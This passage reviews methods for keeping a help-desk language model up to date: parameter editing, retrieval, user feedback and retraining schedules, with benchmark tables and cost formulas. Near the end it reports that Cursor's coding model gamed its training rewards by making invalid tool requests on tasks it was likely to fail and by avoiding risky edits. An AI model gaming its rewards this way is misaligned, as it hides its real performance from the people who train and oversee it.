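This explains a common contrast that Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025) describe in *MEMOIR*. Stored corrections are precise but often miss rephrased questions, while parameter changes generalise better but overwrite earlier edits. Their method tries to combine the advantages by giving each edit a small part of a separate memory layer, and they tested it with up to 15,000 edits.

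Repeated changes to the parameters can also destroy the model. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, traced the collapse to the size of the numbers in W. After the n-th edit,

‖W_n‖² = ‖W_(n−1)‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

The new outputs tend to be larger than the old ones, so W grows. A larger W leads to still larger new outputs, and the growth becomes roughly exponential. Liu and colleagues prevent this by scaling every new output to a fixed length, measured on the unedited model.

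They made one edit at a time on Llama-3-8B through the whole of two collections, 19,086 edits from zsRE and 20,877 from CounterFact. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are earlier methods of changing parameters, and all the figures are percentages:

| | zsRE: edits | zsRE: new wordings | zsRE: unrelated | CounterFact: edits | CounterFact: new wordings | CounterFact: related facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
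| No edits | 36 | 35 | 32 | 7 | 9 | 90 |
| MEMIT | 1 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 51 | 49 |
| AlphaEdit | 22 | 20 | 2 | 66 | 59 | 50 |
| With fixed length | 93 | 88 | 32 | 98 | 83 | 60 |

CounterFact's usual score only measures whether the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so a ruined model still gets about 50%. Even the best method damaged answers that should have stayed the same, lowering the score for related facts from 90% to 60%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the method scored 90% on CounterFact edits but only 55% on new wordings.

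The fixed length preserved general ability for much longer. Earlier methods scored close to zero on standard language tests within about 4,000 edits, while the new method kept most scores stable to the end, though paraphrase recognition declined noticeably. The benefit depended on the editing method. MEMIT lasted about 1,500 edits before collapsing, up from 400, and AlphaEdit lasted more than 21,000, up from 4,000.

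The broadband company receives perhaps 12 error reports a week, or about 600 a year. At that rate, a method that fails after 400 edits would not last a year, but one that can handle 4,000 would last more than six years. Beyond that, handling more edits matters less to the company than whether the model answers correctly when customers ask in their own words.

CounterFact's edits also teach the model false statements, such as that Paris is the capital of a country other than France, instead of correcting its errors. This makes it easy to tell whether an edit worked, since the model is unlikely to have given the new answer before. But a false statement about Paris conflicts with much of what the model has learned about the city, whereas a company's correction usually doesn't conflict with related facts. Correcting a help-desk model could therefore do less damage to those facts than CounterFact's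 edits do.

### Letting the model write its own answer

Many editing studies score models by teacher forcing, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes. The tester gives the model the question and the correct answer, and the model predicts each word of the answer from the correct words before it. If the answer is "Ho Chi Minh City", a model that gets the first word wrong may still score on the other three. A customer would see the wrong first word and whatever the model wrote after it.

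*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every method scored lower when the model had to continue from its own words, and that weaker methods usually lost more. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, scored edits both ways on Llama-3.1-8B. They used about 3,000 edits from MQuAKE, a collection that also tests whether a model can reason with its edited facts. The results, in percentages, were:

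| Method | Edits, teacher forcing | Edits, free writing | New wordings, free writing | Unrelated questions, free writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 31 | 4 | 5 | 71 |
| WISE | 48 | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| AlphaEdit | 91 | 60 | 51 | 21 |
| GLIME | 94 | 83 | 80 | 38 |

Jung and colleagues developed GLIME, which replays a few past edits with each new one, trains on general examples of better and worse replies, and avoids changing the parameters in directions that earlier edits used. The edited model still correctly answered only 18% of questions that required combining an edited fact with other facts. On 743 zsRE edits, it scored 92% with teacher forcing but 67% when it wrote its answers freely.

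GRACE's 4% is hard to reconcile with its F1 of 96 in the original experiments. The models differ greatly in size and design, and a radius that suits one may not suit another. *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found GRACE accurate on the edited questions but poor at generalising. It also gives examples of failures in earlier methods. In one, a model was edited to answer "2006" to a question about an athletics competition, and then gave "2006" as the release date of a television season. A company should test a method on its own model and with free writing before relying on published scores.

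### Editing against retrieval and fine-tuning

The company could also keep its corrections in a searchable store, as in an open-book system. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, compared this with editing and with continued fine-tuning. They built a benchmark, WikiBigEdit, from changes made between February and July 2024 to Wikidata, a public database of facts. They used a language model to turn the changes into 506,035 question-answer pairs, which they divided into eight batches by date.

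The tests covered five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On Llama-2-7B, three methods that change parameters directly, including MEMIT, collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE, which stores edited copies of part of the model, lasted longer, but within 10,000 edits its accuracy fell back to that of the unedited model.

To test retrieval, Thede and colleagues stored every question with its answer and gave the model the two stored pairs most similar to each new question. Accuracy was almost perfect on the stored questions, since their answers were in the prompt, but fell to 79% on rephrased questions and 66% on questions rewritten in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Accuracy on rephrased questions from earlier batches fell as the store grew, because the search returned more irrelevant pairs. Old corrections can therefore become less reliable with retrieval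 too, even though nothing overwrites them.

It also failed on questions that needed two facts. The search found both facts only 10% of the time, and even then the models had trouble combining them. Retrieval at most doubled the answering time.

Thede and colleagues fine-tuned a small set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter, with ten passes over each batch. This worked well for roughly the first 100,000 edits, but accuracy later fell to the unedited model's level or below. When they averaged the adapter's parameters with their earlier values after each batch, the adapter learned more slowly at first but was much more stable, and it did better than the specialised editors over the whole benchmark. But each batch covered between ten days and a month, so this is closer to frequent retraining than to correcting an answer on the day of a complaint.

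Based on this comparison, retrieval is the better first choice for a help desk because the company can add or withdraw a correction immediately. But its closed-book model would need a search program before it could use retrieval.

WikiBigEdit differs from the company's error stream, though, because its edits come from changes to a database, whether or not anyone asked about them. Some questions concern facts that did not change in 2024, such as which continent the city of Krasnodar is in or who taught the medieval scholar Omar Khayyám. The tested models failed on 82% of the questions, so many edits supplied answers that at least some models already knew. Nearly all the questions ask for one property of one person, place or thing. The benchmark is therefore good evidence about storing large numbers of such facts, but weaker evidence about repairing a misunderstood instruction or a poor explanation.

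### Finding the right correction

Any method that stores corrections has to match each question to the right correction. *LadderEdit* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) stored a separate LoRA adapter for each of up to 50,000 edits, on models including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It compressed each adapter as far as it could without failing tests on the edited question, rewordings of it and unrelated questions. About 80% of edits still passed at the strongest compression, and the whole collection took 5.2 times less memory.

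The main tests gave the system the correct adapter for each question, so they measure how well the adapters keep their corrections but do not test the search step, which caused many of the failures in WikiBigEdit. Yu and colleagues report that the memory saving also holds when a program searches for the adapter, but the company would still need to measure how often the search picks the wrong one.

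The order of the edits may also matter. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied methods that rescale each edit's training signal using a running average and spread of the signals so far. In sequences of 20,000 edits on Llama-3-8B, the second half worked better when the model had also received the first half. Early edits seem to help because they make the running estimates more accurate.

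Their mathematical explanation assumes that all edits are independent draws from one distribution. This assumption is reasonable for a long list of facts in one format, but the company's errors change whenever it launches a product or updates the model. After a year of edits about bills, the running averages might be a poor guide to the first errors about a new router. Ma and colleagues recommend warming up their method with a few edits from the same domain, which the company couldn't do before it received any router questions.

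### Learning from users' verdicts

All these editing methods need the correct answer, but a customer may only report that an answer was wrong. If the model says a payment is due on the 1st and the customer clicks "wrong", the company still has to find out that the correct date is the 15th.

*Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested repeated rounds in which users looking for information asked an extractive model questions, read its answers and gave feedback, which the researchers used to improve it. Across experiments with thousands of interactions, the models improved over time under different data conditions, and feedback showed considerable promise for adapting a model to a new subject area. Unlike the editing benchmarks, these experiments let an update change the answers that users judged next.

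Users of a research system probably give feedback much more readily than users of the coding assistant described earlier, who rated very few replies. *Improving Conversational Question Answering Systems after Deployment using Feedback-Weighted Learning* (2020) ignored every unrated answer, assuming that enough rated answers would remain. Its method shows different answers to the same question over time and learns from a right-or-wrong verdict on each. It weights the feedback using importance sampling to allow for how the system picks its answers, but this weighting can't correct for customers who report billing errors more often than router errors.

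Mistaken verdicts can also make up a large part of the complaints, because most answers are right. Suppose the model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, every customer gives a verdict, and 90% of verdicts are accurate. Customers will reject 90 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones, so half the complaints will be about correct answers. If the company turned every complaint into an edit without checking it, it could introduce as many errors as it fixed.

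It is safer to use feedback to improve the search for documents and leave the model unchanged. *FLAIR* (2025) ranks documents for new queries by combining feedback on earlier queries with questions written by a language model. In a test with rounds of 20 repeated queries and 10 new ones, adding the feedback raised recall, the share of relevant documents found, by 8% over the machine-written questions alone. Feedback alone, at its strictest setting, improved recall only slightly on new queries, so the overall gain would probably be smaller at a help desk where fewer questions are repeated.

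## Choosing when to update

Edits can keep individual answers correct from day to day, but the broadband company will eventually need to do a full retraining as new products and new kinds of customer appear. To find a good schedule, it has to measure the cost of retraining and the harm from an outdated model's mistakes in the same unit.

### The price of a retraining

*When to retrain a machine learning model*, by Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, divides time into periods and adds up two costs, errors and retrainings. If a retraining costs c, a wrong answer costs e, and N questions arrive in each period, then over T periods

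total cost = e · N · (α · R + err_1 + err_2 + … + err_T)

where R is the number of retrainings, err_t is the share of period t's questions that the model in service gets wrong, and α = c / (e · N). The number α is the price of a retraining, measured in periods of wholly wrong answers.

Suppose the help desk receives 1,000 questions a week, or about 143 a day. A wrong answer leads to follow-up calls costing £20 on average, and retraining and checking the model costs £1,140. Retraining then costs as much as 57 wrong answers, which the model would produce in 0.4 days if it got every question wrong. With ten times the traffic, it would produce that many in 0.04 days, so a busier service can afford to retrain more often.

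Regol and colleagues also prove a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. If training on one more period of data never changes the error rate in any period by more than L, the best schedule has at most T − √(α / L) retrainings. The limit is only useful when retraining is expensive. If L is 1.4 points a week, the limit for the help desk's cheap retraining is about 50 in a 52-week year. If a retraining cost as much as 40 weeks of wrong answers, the limit would be below zero, so the company should keep the old model all year.

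### A simple interval

Suppose the error rate rises by s a day after each retraining and returns to its starting level at the next one, T days later. The rise averages s · T / 2 over the interval. If a retraining costs a days of wholly wrong answers, it adds a / T to each day's cost, so

extra cost per day = a / T + s · T / 2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The sum is lowest where its derivative, −a / T² + s / 2, is zero, which gives

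best T = √(2a / s)

With a = 0.4 and s = 0.002 (0.2 percentage points a day), the best interval is 20 days. Extra errors then average 2% of each day's questions, and retraining adds the equivalent of another 2%, for a total of 4%.

The company doesn't need to know s precisely. An interval k times the best one multiplies the extra cost by (k + 1/k) / 2. If the company estimates s at a quarter of its true value, it will retrain every 40 days instead of every 20, and if it estimates s at four times its true value, it will retrain every 10. Either way, the extra cost rises by a quarter, from 4% to 5%.

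Taking s to be zero is a much worse mistake, because the formula then gives an infinite interval and the company never updates. A company that looks only at its random test set could easily make this mistake, because the model's score on last year's questions stays the same however outdated the model becomes. After 100 days, its error rate on new questions would be 20 points higher.

Random audits can provide a good enough estimate. Eight weekly audits of 200 questions would measure a rise of 1.4 points a week to within about 0.8 points. An estimate at the bottom of that range would make the interval between updates about 50% longer and add roughly 8% to the extra cost. The twelve classes in Piryani and colleagues suggest that the rate also differs between topics, so the company could handle fast-changing facts separately instead of retraining the whole model often enough to keep up with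 them.

Changing the update interval can't remove the errors that delay adds. If each new model is already D days behind when it goes into service, its error rate is higher by s · D on every day of the interval. In the first section's example, two weeks of label delay and a week of training and checking make D 21 days, which adds 4.2 points. The best interval is still 20 days, because this term doesn't depend on T. But getting each model into service a week sooner would save 1.4 points, more than the one point the company would save by correcting an estimate of s that was off by a factor of four.

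### When errors don't rise steadily

If questions about the payment date make up 5% of traffic, the error rate rises by five percentage points on the day the date changes and then stays level. A retraining that fixes the answer breaks even after eight days (0.4 / 0.05 = 8). Retraining before the change would not have prevented these errors.

Suppose such a jump comes at a random moment about once every 100 days. The error rate then rises by an average of 0.0005 a day, and the formula gives 40 days as the best fixed interval, but retraining soon after each jump works better. With the fixed interval, the company would retrain two and a half times every 100 days on average, at a cost equivalent to one day's worth of wrong answers. It would lose another day's worth because the jump would go uncorrected for an average of 20 days. Retraining once, five days after the jump, would reduce the total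 from 2 days' worth to 0.65.

When the change is recurring, the model's age is a poor guide to its error rate. A model that does badly in July, when many questions are about phone use abroad, may do well again in October without an update. The company would do best to retrain shortly before the summer holidays and include last summer's questions in the training data.

### Forecasting the next models

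Regol and colleagues use the results of earlier models to predict error rates, instead of assuming a steady rise. Their method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF), tests several past models on data from later periods. It then fits a simple regression that predicts the error rate from the dates of the training and test data, the gap between them and measures of how much the data has shifted. The regression can therefore forecast the error rates of models that haven't been trained yet.

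In each period, UPF estimates the total future cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model. It compares the 95th percentiles of the two estimates instead of their averages, which penalizes choices with very uncertain outcomes. If retraining has the lower figure, the company retrains. The regression then learns from the new results before the next decision.

The experiments used five real classification datasets and two artificial ones, Gauss and circles. Regol and colleagues compared UPF with CARA, an earlier method that also weighs costs, and with drift detectors, which signal that the data has changed. The best-known detector, ADWIN, compares older and newer parts of a window of recent data and signals a change when their averages differ by more than chance would plausibly allow. The table gives each method's cost, combined over a range of retraining prices (lower is better):

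| Dataset | UPF | Best competing method | ADWIN | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.578 | 2.715 | 2.810 | 2.422 |
| Gauss | 0.383 | 0.384 | 0.453 | 0.372 |
| Circles | 0.067 | 0.073 | 0.075 | 0.063 |
| Flight delays | 2.287 | 2.275 | 2.635 | 2.230 |
| Fake reviews | 0.1293 | 0.1294 | 0.1298 | 0.1275 |
| Game reviews | 0.319 | 0.320 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| Wildlife photos | 3.050 | 3.737 | 3.737 | 2.497 |

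UPF had the lowest cost on six datasets, and CARA was slightly better on flight delays. On three of the six, UPF's advantage was less than 1%. Its largest advantage, 18% on wildlife photos, comes from only three trials.

In the electricity data, the best number of retrainings depended on the price of retraining. The schedule with perfect foresight never retrained when retraining was expensive, but did so 5.6 times on average when it was cheap. UPF's average rose from 0.1 to 2.5, while ADWIN's stayed at one because it does not use the price.

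Drift detectors can also react to changes that don't affect users. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) measures the harm from using an outdated model by its performance on the queries it receives, and notes that typical detectors ignore those queries. If the company rewrites the manual for a router that no customer asks about, a detector monitoring the manuals may trigger retraining that would fix no errors.

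### Calendars against triggers

A forecaster needs several past models, so most companies would probably begin with a calendar or an alarm. Dasari compared the two in 3,933 simulated runs. In the main experiments, a linear classifier sorts a stream of 10,000 artificial examples into two classes, and the sorting rule changes halfway through. The change is abrupt, gradual (spread over 1,000 examples) or recurring (switching back and forth every 1,000). Each schedule has a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. Training and releasing a model takes 11 to 520 steps, during which the old model stays in service and no other retraining can start.

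The calendar spreads its retrainings evenly over the stream. The error trigger retrains when more than 27% of the last 200 predictions were wrong, and the third schedule retrains when ADWIN detects a change in the error rate. Accuracy after the change, for models that stayed frozen between retrainings, was:

| Schedule | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
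| Error trigger | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Scheduled updates outperformed error-triggered updates by 8.6 points (before rounding) under abrupt change and by 9.8 points under gradual change. Error-triggered updates did 4.1 points better under recurring change, but that difference was not statistically significant. Scheduled updates also had the best average on real records of network intrusions and loan defaults, although Dasari had only three versions of each stream and added artificial changes to them.

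The error trigger performed worse because it used 66–77% of its budget before the change. When releases were quick, it used its whole budget in the first half of the stream, reacting to noise. Its 27% threshold was probably too low. The normal error rate was 23.8%, and a rate measured on 200 predictions has a standard error of 3 points, so the threshold was only about one standard error above normal. Chance alone would put the measured rate over it about one time in seven.

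A release delay of 520 steps happened to fix this fault by keeping the trigger from firing repeatedly. Accuracy after an abrupt change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, about the same as with calendar retraining. A trigger with a higher threshold or a minimum wait between retrainings might therefore do much better than the averages in the table. Dasari suggests adding triggered retrainings to a basic calendar but did not test this.

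ADWIN, by contrast, fired too rarely. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the error rates of two groups of 250 predictions must differ by about 17 points to keep the risk of a false alarm to 0.2%, the level Dasari chose. ADWIN needs an even larger difference because it tries many ways of dividing the window. In the gradual runs, the error rate rose by roughly 27 points over 1,000 examples, so the two halves of a 500-example window would have differed by only about 7 points. To detect a five-point jump, like the one the payment date caused, the company would need about 2,800 checked answers from before the change and as many from after it.

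Slow releases can also disrupt a fixed retraining schedule. Twenty retrainings spread evenly over 10,000 steps are due 500 steps apart. If each takes 520 steps to finish, the next one comes due before the previous model is released and is skipped, so only about ten of the twenty take place. The broadband company would have the same problem if it planned to retrain every week but needed eight days to train, check and release a model.

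### Continuous updates

In other runs, the classifier also adjusted slightly after every example. The schedule of full retrainings then hardly mattered, and none of 54 comparisons showed a practically important difference. On the artificial data, a classifier with only these small adjustments was 77.4% accurate after the change, compared with 65.8% for one that was retrained on a calendar schedule and frozen in between.

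This result may not carry over to language models. Dasari's classifier has only ten inputs, so updating it on one example takes little computation. In the simulated stream of Lin and colleagues, repeated training on errors lowered a language model's accuracy on old questions by 14 points. Dasari's classifier also learned from every example, including those it got right, and received each correct label immediately, whereas a help desk's error stream contains only errors, and the correct answers arrive later.

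Dasari's changes were also far larger than most changes at a help desk. They replaced the whole rule for sorting examples, so the frozen classifier did no better than chance, whereas a new payment date affects a few questions in every hundred. The arithmetic of budgets and overlapping retrainings applies to any model, but we should not expect calendar-based retraining to lead by 8.6 points elsewhere.

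### Setting an alarm on an error stream

Dasari's trigger uses the number of predictions the classifier made and which were wrong, but a complaints file supplies neither. If a marketing campaign doubles the help desk's traffic, complaints may rise from 12 a week to 24 while the error rate stays the same. Each retraining would then prevent more errors, so the best interval would shorten from 20 days to 14, but the company can only work this out if it counts queries as well as complaints.

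A new group of users can raise the error rate just as an ageing model does. Suppose the model gets 10% of household customers' questions wrong and 30% of business customers'. If business customers grow from none to a fifth of the traffic, the overall error rate rises to 14%. Under the earlier formula, 20 days of ageing would produce the same rise. The company should train the model on business questions once, but it has no reason to retrain more often afterwards. Separate error rates for the two groups would show that the rise came from the new customers.

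Late complaints also tend to delay alarms. Complaints about the latest week's answers are still coming in, so that week looks better than it will a month later. The company should compare weeks after equal waiting times, for example by counting only the complaints that arrive within 14 days of each answer.

A random audit is a better basis for an alarm, but it is slow. With 200 questions a week and a normal error rate of 10%, the company must set the threshold about 4.4 points above normal to limit false alarms to one a year. If errors rise by 1.4 points a week, the alarm will typically go off after about three weeks, close to the calendar's 20-day interval. The alarm therefore has little advantage over the calendar when errors rise steadily, but it would catch a sudden ten-point jump much sooner.

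An alarm can lead to actions other than retraining. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tests a system that can also alert staff or return to an earlier model. On five streams with known changes, it retrained fewer times before the first change than a system that could only retrain or do nothing, but its net benefit was equal or better on only one of the five. For the payment date, an alert would probably be enough, because staff could correct the answer with an edit the same day.

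### Checks before release

A gated update goes into service only if the new model passes a test, whichever schedule started the training. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested such a gate on two sizes of the language model Qwen3, using multiple-choice questions. A new version had to do significantly better on 80 questions of the new kind and lose no more than five points on older kinds. One of the four training stages had no new kind of question, so an update could not help there.

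The gate rejected that useless update in all three runs with both models. On the smaller model, it accepted every useful update, and final accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 66.3% to 68.1% for other training methods. Most of the advantage came from replay and other protections against forgetting. Removing the gate lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average and raised it slightly in one of the three runs.

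On the larger model, the gate also rejected a useful update in every run. The new versions were 2.5 to 7.5 points better on a set of financial news messages, but 80 questions were too few to confirm the improvement. For example, a version that fixes eight answers and breaks four is five points better. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, eight or more of the twelve changes would be fixes about 19% of the time, and the gate allowed at most 10%. If an update fixes 10% of answers and breaks 5%, the company would need roughly 270 questions to give it an 80% chance of passing the gate.

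A gate can also show that a model was retrained too soon. With 75 labelled messages from bank customers, the smaller model's update failed the test. With 150, accuracy on those messages rose from 18.2% to 39.8%, and with 300 to 46.8%. These figures come from a single run, but they suggest that the company should collect a reasonable number of router questions before it retrains, even if an alarm goes off on launch day.

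Saeed and colleagues also found that an alarm can go off when accuracy hasn't fallen. When they changed the mix of topics in a stream of news stories, a test on the smaller model's predicted labels detected the change in 95% of streams. The model was about 90% accurate on the changed mixes, compared with 78.5% on its ordinary test questions, partly because news stories were easier than the other tasks. Checking for a drop in accuracy before retraining would prevent unnecessary updates after this kind of false alarm.

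Updating too often may do harm even if each update is cheap. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six open models further on web pages from after their cutoff dates and tested them on questions about the news. Across 191 measurements, the share of answers that went from right to wrong followed roughly

share lost = 0.60 · share gained + 2.5 points

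On this line, an update that corrects 15% of answers breaks 11.5% and leaves the model 3.5 points better. One that corrects 5% breaks 5.5% and leaves it 0.5 points worse. An update breaks even when it corrects 6.25% of answers.

If every update had this fixed loss of 2.5 points, a company should wait to update until the model had enough to learn. But the line combines different models and training settings, and some of the loss probably comes from lucky guesses on true-or-false questions. Öncel and colleagues also found that scores levelled off within the first third of training. They suggest short training runs at regular intervals, but did not compare different intervals.

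### Evidence from question answering

Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026), in *ChurnBench*, came closest to testing update schedules on question answering. Their system answers questions about a simulated company's software licences from stored copies of its data. It renews the records of users and licence assignments every day, prices every week and contract terms every 30 days. An answer counts as stale if it was right when the system copied the data but wrong by the time of the question. The number of stale answers to 180 questions was:

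| | After 1 day | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| With scheduled renewal | 7 | 4 |
| Without renewal | 7 | 45 |

After 28 days with renewal, all four stale answers involved prices. The contract terms were 29 days old by then but caused no errors because contracts rarely changed. This is consistent with the simple interval formula. If a fact changes at random moments λ times a day and the system renews its copy every T days, the copy is out of date about λ · T / 2 of the time, as long as changes are rare compared with renewals. Singh and colleagues, who renewed the data but didn't change the model, recommend setting the intervals from measured rates of change and leave a comparison of different intervals to future work.

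Liška and colleagues updated a question-answering model monthly through 2020 and measured how its scores depended on the time between its last month of training and the date of the question. This is evidence about how quickly a model becomes outdated, but it doesn't identify the update interval with the lowest total cost. In their open-book system, updating the model as well as the documents helped most with questions about frequently mentioned names, for which searches return many redundant or ambiguous passages.

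*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) compared updating one language model every month with training a new one from scratch about every two years, using web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. When half of each month's training was spent on older pages, the monthly model predicted unseen web text about as well as the retrained models or better, with 2.6 times less computing. The two schedules also used different training methods, so the result can't be attributed to the interval alone. Neither schedule was best for every subject. Replaying old pages helped with mathematics but hurt on programming questions from Stack Overflow, where material goes out of date faster.

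Some published triggers have no measured benefit. *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (2026) proposes checking weekly for signs that a search system needs updating, such as a burst of new documents or a growing gap between the live collection and the searchable copy. For all 100 training queries with dated relevant documents, those documents predated the update period, so updating would mostly have added irrelevant documents.

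No published experiment appears to retrain one question-answering model at several intervals on the same stream and compare the total costs. The broadband company could run one on its own log. It would train twelve versions from scratch, each on the data available up to the end of a different month, and score each version on all the later months. Staff could use those scores to calculate the cost of every schedule with whole-month intervals, including irregular ones. The twelve versions would cost £13,680, at £1,140 each. The same scores could also supply the past results that UPF needs.

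### How providers schedule updates

Providers can update different parts of a system at different speeds. *OpenTableRAG* (2026) describes a service that answers questions from a company's financial tables. About half of the tables change every day, so the service updates its searchable index of table contents at midnight, when traffic is low. Table and column descriptions rarely change, and the service updates their indexes only when they do. The midnight update follows a schedule, while a recorded change in the data triggers the other updates, so the service doesn't have to infer from errors that the descriptions have changed.

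Cursor, which makes a programming tool, changes the model itself far more often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company releases a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's parameters. The new version must pass a set of tests before release. In a comparison with live users, the method increased the share of the model's edits that users kept by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

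Short update cycles help here because the model learns best from feedback on its own latest behaviour, but they also let it exploit flaws in the rewards quickly. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, and the model learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It later learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues caught the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and then changed the rewards.

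A help desk that trained its model on customer reactions could have a similar problem if the model learned to give vague answers that nobody complains about. It would also have much less data to learn from. The broadband company receives 1,000 questions a week, so in five hours it would collect about 30, and the model would answer perhaps three of them wrongly. The company may also wait two weeks to learn the correct answer, while Cursor usually gets a user's reaction within an hour.
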